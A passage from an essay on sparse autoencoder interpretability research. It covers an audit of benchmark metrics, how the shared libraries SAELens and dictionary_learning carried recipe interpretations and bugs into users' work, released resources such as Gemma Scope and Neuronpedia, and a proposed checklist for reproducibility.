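He then built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them, so he could check the scores against the right answer. TPP at its usual setting had almost no correlation with how well an autoencoder had recovered the true feature directions. SCR at its usual setting had a positive correlation, but it ranked a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. With 500 features deleted, better autoencoders tended to get lower SCR scores. Chanin recommends dropping both measures. The best of the six was a newer version of the concept-detection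 test that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Real language models may behave differently from his artificial data, but the failures of TPP and SCR on known features make them hard to defend for use on real models.

Given these results, ablations in a formal paper could also have shown only so much. Ablations usually compare autoencoders that differ in one small choice. Chanin trained four such variants with three seeds each and computed 34 scores. Only seven showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded random noise, and four of those measured basic properties such as reconstruction error and the share of live features. Reconstruction error ranked the variants in the same order for every seed, but *Sparse but Wrong* showed that a lower error can come from worse features. An author who ran each ablation once and reported the winner on most of the other scores could easily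 have recommended a change that did nothing.

Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on the same set of tests. They found that TPP scores were "remarkably insensitive" to the amount of training data and took this as a sign that the ability TPP measures needs little data. Chanin's audit makes it at least as likely that TPP failed to detect a difference.

SAEBench, including TPP and SCR, passed peer review at ICML in 2025. Chanin, one of its authors, published his audit the following year, along with the code and the autoencoders he had trained. The tests on artificial data alone took about 60 hours on an H100, a high-end graphics processor. He estimates that the whole project, including unreported exploratory runs, used two to three times as much computing as the reported experiments. Few conference referees could have done that work before deciding whether to accept the original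 paper.

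## Did shared code and trained weights take the place of a methods section?

For many users, shared code and trained weights did take the place of a methods section. They can download a trained autoencoder for a popular open model, or train their own with a library that already contains most of the published training methods. But the people who wrote those libraries first had to interpret the methods, and everyone who used the code inherited their interpretations, including a few mistakes.

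### What a program has to specify

Shared code can resolve gaps and contradictions in a written account, because a program needs a single value for each setting before it will run. In the training manual for SAELens, a widely used library, Decode Research first describes the batch size as a number of tokens, then later as that number multiplied by the length of a passage. A batch in the sample run could therefore contain either 4,096 tokens or about a million. The sample code shows that it contains 4,096, because it calculates the total as 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens.

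Shared code only helps if someone checks the relevant line. Joseph Bloom released his training program along with his GPT-2 autoencoders, but readers only established that he had used passages of 128 tokens after a long comment thread. SAELens now stores the training settings in a small file with each autoencoder, and passage length is one of the library's standard settings. Decode Research suggests that newcomers start with the values in an existing autoencoder's file.

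The other main library, dictionary_learning, dates from late 2023. Marks and Mueller (2023) released it in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, along with two sets of autoencoders for Pythia-70M that they had trained for another project. They followed the recipe in *Towards Monosemanticity*, including what they called its "wacky scheme" for resetting dead features, with two changes. They couldn't store activations for the whole dataset, so they kept a buffer of activations from a few thousand passages, sampled from it until it was half empty, and then refilled it. They also briefly warmed up the learning rate to keep features alive in the first few steps.

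A commenter recommended repeating this warm-up after every reset, and Marks added it to the code. *Dictionary learning via sparse autoencoders on neural network activations*, the library's current guide by Marks, Karvonen and Mueller, lists it as standard behaviour for anyone who uses both warm-up and resetting, so newcomers get the repeated warm-up without having to find the comment.

Marks and Mueller were also unusually frank in the 2023 post about what went wrong. They thought they had set the sparsity penalty too high for their larger dictionaries of 32,768 features each. In layer 2, only about 3,900 of those features were alive, compared with about 4,800 in a dictionary a quarter of the size. They also tried an entropy-based penalty instead of the usual one, and reported that the features either died or fired on nearly every input.

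The reconstruction errors first published for Marks's dictionaries were wrong. On 7 February 2024, five days after Bloom's release, much lower figures replaced them, with a notice above the tables. Marks had commented on that release that Bloom's measurement of one of the dictionaries was better than any of Marks's own published figures, which may well have prompted the correction. A comment under the 2023 post still gives an error of 0.27 for a pruned version of one dictionary, whose corrected error without pruning is 0.018. Pruning may have raised the error that much, or the 0.27 may be on the old scale.

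### How one reading becomes everyone's default

In February 2024, in the comments on *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, Marks explained that the loss in dictionary_learning used the length of the error vector, not the squared length. His reason was that when all the activations double, the error term and the sparsity penalty both double, so the sparsity coefficient has the same effect in layers with different activation scales. But a coefficient from a paper that squares the error has a different effect in dictionary_learning.

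In the toy example at the start, feature three could rebuild the vector (3, 4) alone by firing at 5. If it fires at a lower strength $a$, the two versions of the loss are

$$(5-a)^2 + \lambda a \qquad \text{and} \qquad (5-a) + \lambda a$$

| Sparsity coefficient | Best activation, squared error | Best activation, unsquared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.75 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 |

The squared error causes the gradual shrinkage described there. With the unsquared error, the penalty has no effect on the feature until the coefficient reaches 1, and above that the feature switches off. The change would be less abrupt in real training, which involves many features and vectors, but somebody who copied a coefficient of 4 from a paper could lose most of the dictionary.

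The library's developers later changed the loss. dictionary_learning's *Releases* (2025) includes the entry "Use the correct standard SAE reconstruction loss", which probably refers to the missing square. The same notes, dated 12 February 2025, list repairs to JumpReLU training, to the extra loss that keeps TopK features alive, and to the step that holds feature directions at a fixed length. They don't show how long each error had been in the code, and some may have lasted only days. Still, anyone who had compared TopK with JumpReLU using an earlier copy might have been measuring the effect of a bug. Before this release, which was the library's first as a package, people copied the code whenever they needed it, so a paper that named the library but not the date or version left readers unsure which loss it used.

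SAELens similarly adapted Anthropic's April 2024 recipe. A changelog entry headed "How we train saes replication" lists the addition of gradient clipping, a schedule for the sparsity penalty and rescaling of the activations, all of which Anthropic had described. The manual's sample run also uses Anthropic's learning rate, sparsity coefficient and schedules, but it lasts 30,000 steps instead of 200,000 and subtracts the decoder bias from the input, which Anthropic had stopped doing. Neither difference is noted in the manual. The subtraction could help some users, given what Simon and colleagues later found about centring on protein models, but anyone who trained with the sample and cited Anthropic's recipe would be describing their training incorrectly.

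SAELens also adopted Anthropic's JumpReLU method, and the settings differ in a subtler way. Decode Research's sample sets the initial threshold to 0.1, whereas Anthropic's printed formulas put it at about 1.1. Decode Research may have misread the recipe or decided that the formula didn't match what Anthropic had actually done. Either way, it presents the sample as a way to match Anthropic's setup, and people who copy it won't know that setting the threshold required a choice.

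Defaults matter even when nobody has made a mistake. SAELens sets the number of active features in a TopK or BatchTopK autoencoder to 100 unless the user specifies otherwise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later got their best results with about 200 on layers of two small models. Chanin also helped write SAELens, so the library's developers may disagree with its default, or may consider it a reasonable starting point. Decode Research warns that the defaults may not be optimal for real models.

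The code also keeps changing. SAELens' *Releases* (2025) lists ten versions between 8 September and 10 October of that year. One added decoder rescaling during TopK training. Another, released the same day, changed the evaluation function's default behaviour to match the command line. Before then, two people using the same version of the library could have got different numbers for the same autoencoder if one called the function from a program and the other used the command line.

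A library still has an advantage over a blog post, because users can find errors in public code and fix them for everyone. Groups that each write their own program from a post may make different mistakes that nobody else sees. But the libraries didn't remove the need for a written description of the method. SAELens and dictionary_learning both based their versions of the April 2024 method on Anthropic's prose, and Goodfire, an interpretability company, used the same note as the starting point for the autoencoders it released. The note gave a value for nearly every setting, which is probably why so many people could use it.

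### Most users can skip training

Training a small autoencoder has become cheap. *Adam Karvonen's Shortform* estimates that training six autoencoders with 16,000 features each on 200 million tokens from Gemma 2 2B takes about six hours on a consumer graphics card and costs about $1.20. That's 20 cents each, but the six probably share the cost of running the language model, so training one alone would cost more. The dictionary_learning library has eight tested designs, and adding a new one takes a single file of about 350 lines. Karvonen also points to reproducible baselines on Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B, which newcomers can use to check a first run.

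Many people don't need to train an autoencoder themselves. With a few lines of code, SAELens can load one from Gemma Scope, a free set that Google DeepMind released in 2024 for its Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind trained each autoencoder on at least 4 billion tokens, 20 times as many as in Karvonen's example.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) covers far more than its predecessor. It announces tools for every layer of every size of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Making them involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters. An autoencoder with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B has about 75 million parameters, so a trillion would make roughly 13,000 of them. No newcomer could repeat this work independently, however complete the methods section was.

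The suite includes transcoders as well as autoencoders. A transcoder predicts a layer's output from its input, using a few active features. Marks and Mueller had tried something very similar in 2023, at Max Li's suggestion. They wrote in a few lines that the results "seemed decent" but that they weren't pursuing the idea, and asked anyone who took it up to get in touch.

Neuronpedia lets people explore trained autoencoders without writing code. Soon after Bloom released his GPT-2 autoencoders, the site's developer commented that he had uploaded more than 3,000 features from each of the twelve layers, with example texts. The rest were added later. Visitors could propose an explanation for a feature and have GPT-4 score it. Google's *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* promoted the site as a way to explore Gemma Scope without programming. By 2026 Neuronpedia's *Gemma-3-27B* page offered the Gemma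 Scope 2 features, and the site had tools for steering a model and for circuit tracing, which maps how features in different layers influence one another. Gemma Scope 2 includes cross-layer transcoders designed for circuit tracing, so users can now study computations that span many layers without training the transcoders themselves.

The resources differ in what they disclose about training:

| Resource | Work it removes | Models | What users can learn about training |
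|---|---|---|---|
| dictionary_learning | Writing a training program | Any Hugging Face language model; trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M | The code, and a settings file for each dictionary |
| SAELens | Writing training and loading code | Models in TransformerLens or on Hugging Face | The code, and a settings file for each autoencoder trained with it |
| Gemma Scope | Training | Gemma 2 | A technical report |
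| Gemma Scope 2 | Training, including transcoders | All sizes of Gemma 3 | A technical paper; the announcement names one method but gives no settings |
| Neuronpedia | Collecting examples and building a feature browser | Many, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 3 27B | Whatever the people who trained the features supplied |

For the last three rows, many users may never ask how the training worked, which is often reasonable because they can use the weights without knowing how to train them. But a fault in one set of weights, like the trouble Bloom's autoencoders had with long passages, can then affect many studies. Google DeepMind says that Matryoshka training, the newer method used in Gemma Scope 2, "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". Research that used the original 2024 suite may have inherited those flaws, and readers would need to know which suite, layer and width a study used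 to judge whether they mattered.

Ready-made tools may also influence which models people study. A student choosing between Gemma, which has thousands of trained autoencoders, and a model with none will probably choose Gemma. Nobody in these sources has measured this effect, but most findings about features could end up coming from a few model families.

### Who still has to train one

People whose model has no released autoencoders still need to know how to train them, though they usually don't need to write the code. dams2005, in *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, shared autoencoders for a recent open reasoning model in the SAELens format, so others can download them. Pach and colleagues' repository for models that handle both images and text, *sae for vlm*, uses the autoencoder code from dictionary_learning and adds scripts with the commands for each experiment, including one that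 steers the LLaVA model through features of its image encoder.

The code moves to new domains more easily than the settings do. When Bloom released his GPT-2 autoencoders, he thought he would keep nearly all the design choices for another model but would expect to retune the learning rate, the sparsity coefficient and the number of tokens. Dictionary_learning can rescale activations to a standard size before training, which Marks and colleagues describe as very helpful for carrying settings from one layer or model to another. But it scales them to a mean squared length of 1, whereas Anthropic scales them to a typical length of $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the layer's width. Dividing every activation by $\sqrt{n}$ divides the squared error by $n$ and the penalty by only $\sqrt{n}$, so to keep the same balance

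$$\lambda_{\text{unit length}} = \frac{\lambda_{\text{Anthropic}}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

For a layer of width 512, Anthropic's coefficient of 5 becomes about 0.22. A user who turned on the library's scaling and entered 5 would apply a penalty about 23 times too strong, even with the right loss.

Rescaling also wouldn't help with the oversized entries that Simon and colleagues found in protein models, because uniform scaling leaves them just as large relative to the others. A researcher in a new scientific domain can't learn about this problem from a configuration file copied from a language model.

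The shared code also has gaps for people working with large models. Karvonen notes that dictionary_learning isn't optimised for them and can't split the work across several graphics cards. Decode Research has found that autoencoders often train badly in bfloat16, a number format that saves memory, but isn't sure why. The warning is useful to people who would choose bfloat16 because they are short of memory, but without an explanation they have to test it on their own model.

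### What a short post could add

Much of the missing information would fit on one page. The sample run in the SAELens manual is a good example, because it uses a one-layer model that writes simple children's stories and that anyone can download. Its settings come to about a dozen lines:

```
model:                  tiny-stories-1L-21M
activations:            output of the layer of neurons (width 1,024)
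text:                   TinyStories, in passages of 256 tokens
features:               16,384
training:               30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens (122.88 million)
sparsity coefficient:   5, reached after 1,500 steps
learning rate:          0.00005, falling over the last 6,000 steps
input scaling:          expected_average_only_in
subtract decoder bias:  yes
number format:          float32
random seed:            42
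library and version:    SAELens, ...
```

We would add the results of one reference run, including L0, the reconstruction error, the model's prediction loss with and without the autoencoder, and the number and length of the test passages. The share of dead features also needs a definition. Marks and colleagues count a feature as alive if it fires at least once in 8,192 random tokens, and by that definition only 22% to 45% of the features in their residual stream dictionaries are alive. But a feature that fires on average once in 10,000 tokens has a 44% chance of not firing in a sample that small. Marks and colleagues state the sample size, so readers can tell that the true share of live features is probably higher.

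A list of changes that didn't help would need one line per change, with the value the authors tried and its effect on L0 and error. The last part is a dated change log. For example, Bloom's download page for the GPT-2 weights could have included the line "February 2024: ghost gradients did not work as described in this release; weights unchanged."

The extra time for the authors might look like this. The hours are assumptions, not measurements, and they suppose that the team has already finished the work and kept its logs:

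| Addition | Assumed extra time |
|---|---|
| Export and check the configuration file | 15 minutes |
| Evaluate one reference run and define the metrics | 1 hour |
| List five changes that did not help, with figures | 1.5 hours |
| Start the change log | 15 minutes |
| Total | 3 hours |

A team that hadn't kept notes on its failures might need a day or two. It could also rerun the five changes on the small model. Karvonen's six autoencoders took six hours to train on 200 million tokens, so six runs of 123 million tokens should take under four hours on the same card and cost less than a dollar. Both figures would probably be much lower, because the language model is about a hundred times smaller.

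Each part would have prevented a different problem in the cases described earlier. A configuration file would have shown whether Anthropic used 10 or 20 as its JumpReLU coefficient, but it wouldn't have revealed the misprinted formula, since it lists settings and not equations. The reference run would have exposed the misprint, because a reader who follows the recipe on the same model and gets an L0 of 300 instead of the reported 60 knows something is wrong before working for a week on another model. Users of ghost gradients would have learned from the change log which bug fixes had made the method unnecessary.

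Confidentiality needn't be an obstacle, because a company can publish the reference run on an open model and keep its own model out of the file. The settings might not carry over to a much larger model, and the company would still have to decide how much to publish about that. This matters less for newcomers, since most of them start with small open models. On the assumptions above, two readers who each saved an hour and a half would together save as much time as the extra three hours of work took.
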